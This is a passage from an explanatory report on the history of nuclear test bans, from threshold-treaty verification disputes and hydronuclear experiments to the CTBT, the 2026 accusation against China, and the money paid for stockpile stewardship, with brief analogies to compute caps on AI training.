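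The evidence that the Soviet Union complied is stronger. By some estimates, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons, but the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Half of all tests at exactly the limit should read slightly above it. Sykes and his colleagues estimated the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 at 140 to 161 kilotons, averaging 150. Livermore also concluded from its own statistical studies that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Livermore opposed further restrictions on testing, so it had little reason to clear the Soviet Union.

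### The joint experiments of 1988

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The explosion's shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and the engineers calculate the yield from how fast it shortens. The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismic methods could be equally accurate at a calibrated site.

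CORRTEX also could not help find secret tests, because engineers have to prepare the hole in advance. Van der Vink and Paine argue that this limitation was the method's main attraction for some officials, since years of talks about CORRTEX would delay a complete ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that supported further limits on testing, so he was not neutral. But they quote Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988, soon after leaving a senior Pentagon post, that government opponents of a ban regarded the method's limitations "as virtues".

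Scientists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they planned for each country to set off a nuclear explosion at its own site while both sides measured it there. The first took place in Nevada in August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The White House said in a statement that the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

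In Nevada, however, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, the planned yield. The State Department insisted that the test was legal, and it very likely was, since the CORRTEX reading exceeded the limit by less than the method's stated margin of error. But measurement error was also a fair defence of the Soviet tests that the United States had been calling likely violations.

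In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), these allowed on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, so the inspection rules the two countries had spent years negotiating were never applied to a Soviet test under the treaty.

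### Experiments below one pound, 1958–61

The hydronuclear experiments of the 1958–61 moratorium were at the opposite end of the scale. In these experiments, ordinary explosives compress so little nuclear material that any chain reaction releases almost no energy. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), by two Los Alamos scientists, gives the official history.

In June 1959, eight months into the moratorium, weapon designers at Los Alamos reported that some warheads might fail the single-point safety test. The problem affected four weapon systems that had entered service the year before. The laboratory could not explode a warhead to check, and the computers of the time were not good enough to settle the question by calculation, so it proposed very small experiments. President Eisenhower approved them on the understanding that none would release more nuclear energy than a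 pound (about half a kilogram) of high explosive, and his administration ruled that they were not nuclear weapon tests.

Los Alamos carried out 35 hydronuclear experiments between January 1960 and the summer of 1961, and Livermore carried out a smaller number in Nevada. The physicists started with very little nuclear material, increased the amount in small steps, and stopped below the agreed ceiling. Most of the early experiments released no more nuclear energy than a thousandth of a pound of explosive would, and the largest release at Los Alamos was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound. The public knew almost nothing about the programme until Eisenhower's science adviser described it in a 1976 memoir.

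The experiments showed which weapons were unsafe, but designers could fix a weapon only if they already had a safer version that they trusted. For one warhead, they had by luck tested a safer version at full yield before the moratorium, so they modified the weapons already in service. In 1966 a bomber carrying some of these modified weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain, and the explosive in one went off without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt say that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the change. For another weapon, the experiments showed what a safe design would look like but not whether it would work. Designers had to wait until testing resumed, and then needed a long series of full tests to make that weapon both safe and effective.

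Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country that relies on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble when it stops testing, which was the laboratories' usual view. They also say that small hydronuclear experiments contribute "essentially nothing" to new designs of the modern type. Modern primaries use boosting, in which a little fusion fuel greatly increases the fission yield. Boosting starts only after the device has released a good deal of energy, and a hydronuclear experiment ends long before that point.

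### Hundreds of tons, kilograms or nothing

In the late 1970s the Carter administration decided that under a complete test ban it would still allow itself experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds, but the talks on the ban failed. In 1986 and 1987 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union accepted the same limit, but neither vote led to a limit.

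The question came back when countries began negotiating the CTBT. A mid-1990s newsletter from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), an American research group critical of nuclear weapons, lists the exceptions the nuclear powers wanted. The United States asked to keep hydronuclear experiments of up to four pounds, Russia wanted a few tens of tons, and France several hundred tons. China wanted several hundred tons as well if the treaty allowed any exceptions, because it thought a lower limit would favour the superpowers. Campaigners against nuclear weapons objected to all of these exceptions. The Western States Legal Foundation's *Laboratory Testing* warned that they would turn a complete ban into another threshold treaty.

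The US government asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise it on defence, what tests of each size would be worth. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, published the group's findings that August:

| Size of test | What it could show | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether the primary reaches full yield and ignites the secondary | Possibly needed to approve the repair of a very serious fault |
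| Up to 500 tons | Whether boosting starts properly | Some added confidence, if tests continue indefinitely |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of what happens before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| Up to 4 pounds | Whether an accident could cause a nuclear yield | No present or expected need |
| No self-sustaining chain reaction | How weapon materials behave | Useful, and should stay legal |

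The value of a test falls in steps rather than in proportion to its yield. If the limit had been cut from 150 kilotons to a little over 10, American designers could still have observed both stages of a weapon. At 500 tons, they could no longer have tested the secondary and would have had to extrapolate the primary's full yield from the first moments of boosting. Below the point where boosting starts, they would have learned very little about performance. This is why the 150-kiloton limit was so mild. How much a compute cap would hold back AI research likewise depends on whether there are sizes below which researchers can learn little from a training run about larger ones.

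The 500-ton limit was the only low threshold with much to offer the United States, but Drell and colleagues found that a few years of testing at that size would not be enough. The main worry was that old warheads would need new parts, made by slightly different methods, and the laboratories would have to test rebuilt warheads for decades to check those parts. A few years of tests before a final halt would improve the computer codes but do little for warheads rebuilt later. The United States would therefore need a permanent right to test at 500 tons, which the group agreed would amount to a threshold treaty. It thought other measures, such as inspecting the warheads and giving their primaries a larger margin for error, deserved higher priority.

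These judgements apply to a country that has carried out more than a thousand tests and has no plans for new designs. A less experienced country could learn far more from the same tests. According to the IEER newsletter, explosions of a few hundred tons can provide most of the essential data on boosted and thermonuclear weapons.

Low limits would also have been much harder to enforce. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Executive Summary* says seismologists could monitor explosions above 10 kilotons with high confidence. Below one or two kilotons, they could not reliably tell a nuclear test muffled by a large cavern from a small earthquake or a mining blast. Monitors have the same difficulty under a complete ban, but they need to prove only that a nuclear explosion took place, not its size. This was a considerable advantage after the dispute over the Soviet tests.

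On 11 August 1995, a week after JASON's findings became public, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. The findings had made this easier by showing that tests within the four-pound limit his own negotiators had asked for would be of very little use. Zero was also easier to defend to other countries, because each nuclear power had proposed a limit that suited its own laboratories, and any limit above zero would have let some countries learn more than others.

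## What does the 1996 treaty forbid, and has it held?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size, but not designing nuclear weapons. It has never entered into force, but the five older nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have declared no test explosion since 1996. The United States accuses Russia and China of secret tests too small for the monitoring network to identify, and in October 2025 President Trump threatened to resume American testing.

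### A ban on explosions

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (1996) commits each country not to set off a "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and to prevent one anywhere under its control. It also forbids causing, encouraging or taking part in a nuclear explosion by anyone else. Negotiators based the wording on the 1963 treaty but left out its list of environments, so the ban covers underground explosions too.

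The words "any other nuclear explosion" also rule out explosions for purposes such as excavation. For much of the negotiation, China wanted to keep that option. A future review conference may consider allowing them, but only if every country there agrees.

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the US State Department's analysis for the Senate, excerpted in FAS's *Article I*, American negotiators decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. A definition with a number in it could have reopened the argument over how many pounds or tons to allow.

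The nuclear powers rely instead on a shared understanding, the zero-yield standard, which bans any explosive nuclear chain reaction, however small. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in a September speech, *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that all five powers take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes at least one more to split, on average. The treaty allows subcritical experiments, which stay below that point, but rules out hydronuclear experiments like those Los Alamos carried out in 1960 and 1961, which can go slightly beyond it.

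The treaty does not ban every release of nuclear energy. The State Department's list of permitted activities includes computer modelling, hydrodynamic tests, subcritical experiments, pulsed reactors, and the fusion of tiny fuel pellets with lasers. Some of these release nuclear energy. Pulsed reactors run on a self-sustaining chain reaction but don't explode. For laser fusion, American officials relied on their 1975 statement that millimetre-sized pellets are not "nuclear explosive devices" as long as a vessel safely contains the energy.

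The United States also reads the treaty as allowing it to design, develop and produce nuclear weapons, and to change the ones it has. Countries may even prepare for a test. Negotiators rejected a ban on preparations because it would have been hard to define and expensive to verify. The United States also opposed the ban because it wanted to be able to resume testing.

The shift from test explosions to other methods of weapons research was part of the bargain from the start. President Clinton had announced in August 1995, a year before the treaty text was final, that American weapons research would continue without explosions, so other governments knew this when they signed.

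### The preamble and the American reading

The preamble states a broader aim than Article I. It says that an end to nuclear explosions would constrain "the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and stop the development of "advanced new types".

Countries without nuclear weapons cared a great deal about the treaty's preamble because it was one of the few parts they could still hope to influence. The nuclear powers were settling important questions about the ban's scope and verification among themselves, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, submitted a paper on the preamble in January 1996.

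In the State Department's view, which FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* reproduces, the treaty doesn't prohibit new types of weapon or improvements to old ones. The preamble only recognises that a halt to explosions will constrain such work.

This reading is legally strong because the binding duties are in Article I and concern only explosions. But it treats the preamble as a prediction, which could prove wrong. A laboratory that developed an advanced new weapon without an explosion would comply fully with the treaty while defeating one of its stated purposes.

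### Why the treaty is not in force

The Geneva conference that negotiated the treaty could act only by consensus, and India refused to agree to the text. Supporters took it instead to the United Nations General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3 in September 1996.

The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named countries have all ratified it, according to President Clinton's message to senators in the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997). These countries took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. The rule ensures that the ban can't take effect without the countries most able to build a bomb, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto.

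Nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty without ratifying it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Support is close to universal elsewhere. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing to enforce the treaty, counted 178 ratifications in February, and signatures had reached 188 by September.

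The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty in October 1999. Approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests, and that the laboratories had not yet proved they could maintain American weapons without testing. No later president has asked for another vote. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* records that Barack Obama promised to pursue ratification but did not follow through. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, though it would support the monitoring network.

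The Russian government presented the 2023 withdrawal of its ratification as matching the American position. Russia remains a signatory, so the withdrawal did not permit it to test. The immediate legal effect was to raise the number of missing ratifications preventing the treaty from entering into force from eight to nine.

Under general treaty law, a country that has signed a treaty should not defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending. In September 2016 the five older nuclear powers declared that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the 1996 treaty, and the UN Security Council recognised their statement in a resolution. The Arms Control Association therefore considers every signatory legally bound not to test. This is open to challenge for the United States, because the duty lasts only until a country makes clear that it does not intend to join,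 and the Trump administration has said it will not seek ratification.

Even if the treaty entered into force, a country could withdraw on six months' notice after deciding that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Clinton told the Senate that he would be prepared to use this clause if his officials could no longer vouch for an essential weapon without testing it.

American law is also a weak barrier. A 1992 law prohibited underground tests after September 1996, but only until a foreign country carried out a test. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that several countries have tested since then.

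### Thirty years with ten tests

Three countries have openly tested since the treaty opened for signature, and none of them had signed it. India and Pakistan each set off a short series of explosions in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. If each day of explosions in India and Pakistan counts as one test, that makes ten tests in 30 years, compared with an average of about 40 a year over the previous 51 years.

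The treaty doesn't fully explain why the major powers stopped testing. The Soviet Union had stopped in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations began. France and China are better evidence of the treaty's influence. During the talks, both announced that they needed some final tests, and both finished in 1996, which suggests that they were trying to finish before the treaty was ready. Since then, the treaty has probably helped mainly by making it politically harder to resume testing, because a government that tested now would be breaking a commitment that nearly every country has made.

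### How the network detects an explosion

Most of the monitoring system the treaty calls for is already operating. By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities worldwide. The host countries own and operate the facilities, and a data centre in Vienna makes the readings available to all members.

Seismic stations are the main means of detecting underground tests. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake usually comes from two masses of rock sliding past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Other stations detect sound in the oceans and, in the atmosphere, infrasound, which is too low for people to hear.

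None of these signals can prove that an explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical explosion can produce similar ones. Radionuclide stations provide the proof by sampling the air for radioactive particles and gases. Gas from an underground test may seep to the surface and drift to a station, but a well-sealed test may release too little to detect.

The CTBTO (2026) said in a statement on 6 February that the network can identify explosions with a yield of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and that it detected all six North Korean tests. Fewer stations record a signal from smaller explosions, and the signal's cause is harder to establish. Testing inside a large cavern, a method called decoupling, weakens the signal further because less of the shock reaches the rock.

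The JASON scientists thought in 1995 that small tests started to offer the United States real benefit at about the same size, five hundred tonnes. A country with as much experience would therefore learn little from an ordinary test small enough to escape notice. Clinton made a similar argument to the Senate. He admitted that the treaty could conceivably be evaded in several ways, but judged that tests the United States might miss would not undermine its deterrent. These arguments are weaker for decoupled tests, which could be larger and still escape notice, and for newer nuclear states, which have more to learn from small tests.

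The treaty lets any member request an on-site inspection in doubtful cases, based on the network's data or on its own intelligence. A council of 51 members must decide within four days, and approval requires at least 30 votes. The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and may stay for 60 days, or up to 130 if the council agrees. The inspected country can protect sensitive sites that have nothing to do with the treaty.

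Winning the 30 votes needed for an inspection might be difficult if the suspect were a powerful country, since 22 members could block it by abstaining. Nobody can request an inspection yet, because the treaty has not entered into force.

### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told diplomats in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and used decoupling to hide its activities, according to a CNN report on the website of the television station KRDO. He gave no further details about the 2020 test.

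China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, rejected the accusation on 11 February and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. Citing the CTBTO, he said its network had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test at the time (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

Six days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, supplied some evidence. He described a seismic signal of magnitude 2.75 near Lop Nur, China's old test site, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a paper from the JIIA, a Japanese foreign policy institute.

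On the same day the CTBTO gave a fuller account, saying its network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, so its data alone could not establish the cause with any confidence. This weakens Li's argument, because the network can't rule out an explosion that small either, but it doesn't help the American case much, since something other than a nuclear test could have caused the events.

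Outside experts have not settled the matter. In October, in another speech published by the Arms Control Association, Kimball said that data from other civilian seismic networks were also inconclusive. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation, but that it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts.

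The US government may have good intelligence that it has not published. But its accusations against the Soviet Union in the 1980s rested partly on a faulty correction to seismic data, which is a reason for caution. Everyone at least agreed that the Soviet explosions were nuclear tests, whereas the public evidence in the Chinese case doesn't show whether there was a nuclear explosion at all.

Suspicions of this kind predate President Trump's return to office in 2025. The defence analyst Mark Schneider, who supports a return to testing, points out in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2026) that six successive State Department reports, four of them under President Biden, described covert Russian and Chinese testing. *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), an arms control brief from Deep Cuts, describes long-standing suspicion among the United States, Russia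 and China that one or more of them had carried out very low-yield tests.

A limit of zero makes such suspicions hard to dispel. All three countries may legally carry out subcritical experiments at their old test sites, and a distant monitoring station can't distinguish one of these from an illegal experiment that releases nuclear energy equivalent to a few pounds of TNT.

### The threat to resume testing

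At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". He wrote that the process would begin immediately.

It was not clear what he meant. The Department of War is responsible for missiles and bombers, while the Department of Energy looks after warheads and would carry out any nuclear explosion. Many people assumed he meant explosive tests, but others thought he meant missile tests. *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, by the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025), complained that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did nothing to clear this up. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said that the tests under discussion would not be nuclear explosions.

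The phrase "on an equal basis" is also ambiguous. The tests that the United States attributes to Russia and China are very small. Matching them would mean carrying out the kind of experiment that JASON considered of little use to American laboratories. A full-scale test would teach designers more, but would go well beyond anything the United States has accused either country of doing.

Most of what followed was diplomatic. Two weeks after the announcement, the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution in favour of bringing the treaty into force, according to the Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2025). In his February 2026 speech, DiNanno warned that Trump was prepared to resume testing (The Washington Times, 2026). Russia had made its own threat in late 2025, and denies that it has been testing. In September 2026, Kimball said that the administration had taken no active steps that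 year towards an explosive test, but he believed the White House was still exploring its options. Kimball campaigns against testing, so he would have good reason to publicise such preparations if he knew of any.

Schneider's case for resuming tests rests on the claim that America's rivals are already testing in secret, breaking a limit that the United States observes. Even if that is true, American tests wouldn't necessarily help. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* reports that the directors of the weapons laboratories and the government agency that oversees them have concluded that explosive tests aren't needed to keep the arsenal reliable.

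Other countries would also have more to gain from a new round of testing than the United States would. Experts who spoke to Losey (2025), in *Experts*, agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, others would follow and get a chance to catch up. China has declared fewer than 50 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. This argument seems persuasive, especially since American laboratories have had decades to study their own test results and Chinese laboratories have much less to study.

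### Better detection and mutual visits

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to study how to detect decoupled nuclear tests. The NNSA (2026), the Energy Department agency that manages the weapons laboratories, said researchers recorded the explosion with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and gas samplers. They also added tracer substances to the explosion to study what escaped from the tunnel. They will use the data to check their models of underground explosions and improve the software that picks out suspicious signals.

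The experiment can't show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020, though the agency's announcement presented a Chinese test there as an established fact. The experiment is useful for future cases because, if analysts learn to recognise weaker signals, a country will have to keep its secret tests smaller and will learn less from them.

Letting rivals watch is the most promising way to resolve disputes over the smallest experiments, which better sensors will not settle. Arms control groups suggested measures of this kind at the test sites in 2005, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of the NNSA, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. An on-site observer could confirm that no self-sustaining chain reaction had taken place, which no distant seismic station can do.

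China has shown signs of interest in reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. In October 2026 CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had been discussing such visits and that China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in its account of the CNN report, added that the officials had talked about opening test sites as well as laboratories. But these were informal conversations held alongside other meetings, and neither government had publicly confirmed them when the news came out.

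## Why did each ban come with money for substitutes?

American presidents won support for the test bans of 1963 and 1996 partly by promising to pay for the weapons research that would remain legal. The armed forces and the laboratories had enough influence in the Senate to endanger a treaty, and they wanted money, staff and facilities in return for accepting one. The move to other methods after each ban therefore happened partly because the government paid for it.

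### What the Joint Chiefs asked for in 1963

In June 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, judged a complete test ban incompatible with national security if it neither allowed tests too small to identify nor provided adequate inspections, according to their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara*. A treaty that still allowed underground tests was easier for them to accept, but President Kennedy could not count on their support. Burr and Montford think the Chiefs could have doomed his plans by testifying against him in the Senate.

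The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out their terms on 12 August, a week after the signing, in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They expected the Soviet Union to keep its probable lead in the largest weapons and to catch up in the smallest by testing underground. They would accept these risks if the government adopted four safeguards: running a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests, maintaining modern laboratories that would attract and keep good scientists, staying ready to resume open-air testing, and improving its monitoring of other countries.

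Their most serious reservation was a fear of "a euphoria in the West" that would make governments less willing to spend on defence. A public promise to fund the laboratories was some protection against that.

Keeping scientists was difficult. A letter to Kennedy in the CIA's *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty*, dated 24 September 1963, cited his own warning that top scientists will not keep preparing for an experiment that may never take place.

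In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that underground testing would continue vigorously, with the staff, equipment and money it needed. He also promised strong laboratories and "a vigorous program of weapons development". The Senate approved the treaty two weeks later. Kennedy's letter expressed hope for a wider ban, but his promises strengthened the institutions most likely to oppose one.

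### Resistance in the 1970s

In 1974 the laboratories got a generous limit rather than new money. Ernest Graves, an Army general involved in the negotiations, recalled that the first proposal he heard was for a limit of 50 kilotons. He asked the laboratories to study it, and they jointly concluded that such a limit would be a real problem for improving designs. The final limit was 150 kilotons.

President Carter's attempt at a complete ban met much stronger resistance. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, became his chief negotiator in January 1979. In York's account, which Mian quotes, the negotiators had by then settled nearly all the general points and about half the details. York thought they could finish in six months if their governments had the political will. He blamed their failure to finish on opposition from most of the military, including the Joint Chiefs, and from "essentially,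 the entire permanent civilian nuclear staff".

The opponents told Carter's team that only occasional full-scale tests could show that old weapons still worked, and that rebuilt weapons would need testing too. They also wanted tests to make bombs safer, fit warheads to new missiles and learn more about weapon effects. York thought the argument that the laboratories needed testing to keep their experienced designers was perhaps more important. To answer that argument, the government would have had to give the designers other work, because evidence that old weapons were reliable didn't address it.

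The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, puts more weight on rivalry. It says the Chiefs and the laboratories saw testing as a way to keep up with or stay ahead of the Soviet Union in producing new weapons. Hugh DeWitt, a critic inside the laboratories, argued in 1983 that they should stop opposing a ban.

York's explanation is probably incomplete. The National Academies say that Carter put off difficult decisions on the test ban because he needed senior officers to support SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan then ended the prospects for an agreement. To reassure the military, Carter's negotiators had also planned a treaty that would reportedly last only three years, after which the United States might test again. The plan offered the laboratories no new programme to replace testing.

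### The 1992 moratorium and an offer from the laboratories

In 1992 Congress passed a law to end American nuclear testing. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, by the physicist von Hippel (2019), describes it as a response by members of both parties to a Soviet moratorium. The law suspended testing for nine months, then allowed up to 15 tests, three of them with Britain, to fix specific safety or reliability problems before a complete halt at the end of September 1996. President George H. W. Bush objected to the law and signed it very reluctantly. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* (Spring, 1999), a Heritage Foundation paper against the 1996 treaty, points out that the same law funded programmes Bush supported.

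In the spring of 1993 the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, received a request to approve all 15 tests. She astonished her staff by not agreeing at once, and called in the laboratory directors and several outside experts, including von Hippel. He and a retired Livermore weapons expert doubted that the tests met the law's conditions. For example, a safety test had to involve adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead, but the Navy had already rejected the only new feature available, a less sensitive explosive for submarine missile warheads.

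Sidney Drell, the lead author of the later JASON study, favoured the tests because he thought the laboratory directors would support a permanent ban only if they could carry out these tests first. But O'Leary seemed unconvinced. As von Hippel remembers it, Al Narath, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, then said that if the laboratories got as much money for not testing as for testing, "we could see it your way".

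This is von Hippel's memory of a remark made 26 years earlier, and he had opposed the tests. Narath also had less to lose than the other directors, because Sandia designs a weapon's electronics and not its nuclear parts. Still, what followed looks a lot like the deal he described. In July President Clinton extended the moratorium. By September one of his national security staff was making the budget office keep spending at least $3.6 billion a year on the weapons programme, and the laboratories had great freedom in how to use the money.

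Each director named investments that would be essential to his laboratory's support for a ban. Livermore wanted the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments. Los Alamos wanted a machine to X-ray hydrodynamic tests, and Sandia wanted a microelectronics centre.

### Clinton's six safeguards

Two years later the government had to decide how complete the ban should be. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked the three laboratory directors whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing weapons safe and reliable. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, recorded in 2001, Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, recalled replying that he could not say yes, but also could not promise the weapons would stay reliable without tests. Hecker believed that a clear yes from the directors would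 have led Shalikashvili to recommend testing.

When Clinton came out for a zero-yield ban that August, he attached six conditions. The White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997) says that the treaty "is conditioned on" them. The International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, a government fact sheet, summarises what they cover. They closely resemble the Chiefs' list of 1963:

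| Purpose | Safeguards of 1963 | Safeguards of 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue experiments | Vigorous underground testing | Stockpile stewardship, with a broad range of experiments |
| Keep the scientists | Modern laboratories and research programmes | The same, in nearly the same words |
| Be able to test again | Readiness to resume open-air tests | Readiness to resume underground tests |
| Watch other countries | Better monitoring and knowledge of rivals' programmes | Two safeguards, one on monitoring and one on intelligence |
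| Have a way out | No separate safeguard | Withdrawal and testing if the deterrent's safety or reliability is in doubt |

Stewardship, the programme of inspection, experiments and simulation, filled the role that underground testing had in 1963. The safeguard on laboratories barely changed. Clinton's version repeats the Chiefs' phrase about "continued progress in nuclear technology", although the 1996 treaty was meant, according to its preamble, to help constrain the improvement of nuclear weapons.

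Clinton also required an annual review of whether the weapons were safe and reliable. In his interview, Hecker credits the idea to Shalikashvili, who wanted to make it easier for a director to report a loss of confidence. Hecker also describes how Victor Reis, the Energy Department official in charge of the weapons programme, used the ban to raise money. Reis argued that politicians who wanted both a ban and dependable weapons would have to pay for them, and took the directors with him to make the case to Congress. Hecker's account is good evidence that the ban helped to fund the substitutes, since his own laboratory benefited.

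### From $4.5 billion a year to more than Cold War spending

Garwin wrote in 1997 that the stewardship budget would average about $4.5 billion a year over the next five years. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, put the total at $60 billion over 13 years, or about $4.6 billion a year. Allowing for inflation, $4.5 billion then was worth between $6 billion and $7 billion in 2016.

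Von Hippel's chart of the Energy Department's weapons spending, in 2016 dollars, shows that the decline after the Cold War ended in 1995, as stewardship began. By 2019 annual spending was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80 per cent, so the department was spending more than five times as much per weapon.

But the budget increase is a poor measure of what it cost to give up testing, partly because the later budgets also covered different work. In the late 1990s the United States was making no new weapons, and it was shrinking its weapons complex from 29.1 million square feet of floor space in 1985 to a planned 6.4 million in 2005, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000). By 2019 the department was refurbishing whole types of warhead and developing a replacement for one of them. Von Hippel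 also blames part of the growth on poor management, and suspects the profit-seeking companies now running the laboratories added to it.

### A necessary price or an indulgence?

Supporters of stewardship thought a test ban needed it to last. In 1995 confidence in American weapons depended largely on the people who had designed and tested them, and those people would soon retire. Hecker wanted new tools ready in time for these people to try them. He preferred a strong research programme without tests to a weak one with an occasional test, because he doubted that a laboratory limited to routine checks would attract people able to solve a serious problem.

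Disarmament campaigners thought the government was paying designers to carry on as before. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation complained that stewardship would let designers develop new bombs in "computer simulated virtual reality". Spring had the opposite objection, that the programme relied on unproven technology that scientists could not check against a real explosion. He also doubted that any president would use the promised right to withdraw, since the United States almost never left arms control treaties.

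Garwin thought that existing weapons could stay safe and reliable for at least several decades without tests, but he objected to how the government planned to spend the money. He wanted the main effort to go into taking apart 11 weapons of each type every year and inspecting every part. New facilities competed with this "less exciting" work for money and skilled people. He wrote that only a portion of the National Ignition Facility's work bore directly on stewardship, and that much of that portion was meant to maintain expertise in case the ban collapsed.

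Garwin described a simpler alternative, in which the laboratories would replace parts on a fixed schedule whether or not they had found a fault. This might cost less, but managers would have to stop engineers from changing the design or manufacture of parts they could not fully test. The laser's rising cost supports his concern about new facilities. He put the cost at $1.3 billion in 1997, while von Hippel put it at $3.5 billion in 2019, a much larger rise than inflation explains.

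The laboratories replied that they would use the new facilities to recruit and judge their scientists. Designers had once made their careers by conducting successful tests, which they could no longer do. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the question was whether his staff could "keep from fooling ourselves about how good we are". He thought they could with the new facilities, but that they had no chance without them.

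Tarter makes a good case for experiments that can prove a designer wrong, but he doesn't show that the country needed every facility the directors asked for. Garwin is probably right that maintenance alone would have cost less. However, a cheaper programme might not have won the directors' support, because they wanted to keep the ability to design weapons as well as maintain old ones. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 despite the more expensive offer.

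### What would have continued without the money?

Most of the underground testing after 1963 would probably have happened without Kennedy's promises, though they may have protected the programme from later cuts. The United States was already testing underground before the treaty, and competition with the Soviet Union gave it a strong reason to continue.

The money made more difference in the 1990s. The government had stopped developing and producing new weapons in 1989, spending was falling, and von Hippel says that some officials considered Livermore redundant. In his view, the laser helped the laboratory survive. Without the deal, the laboratories would probably still have inspected weapons and replaced worn parts, because most of that work had never depended on test explosions. It is much less certain that the government would have built the laser or kept a second full-sized design laboratory.

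The American government paid for many of the substitutes, so a ban without such funding may shift less research to substitutes than the test bans did. A compute cap would differ because AI companies that could still sell smaller models would have their own money and reasons to look for substitutes.

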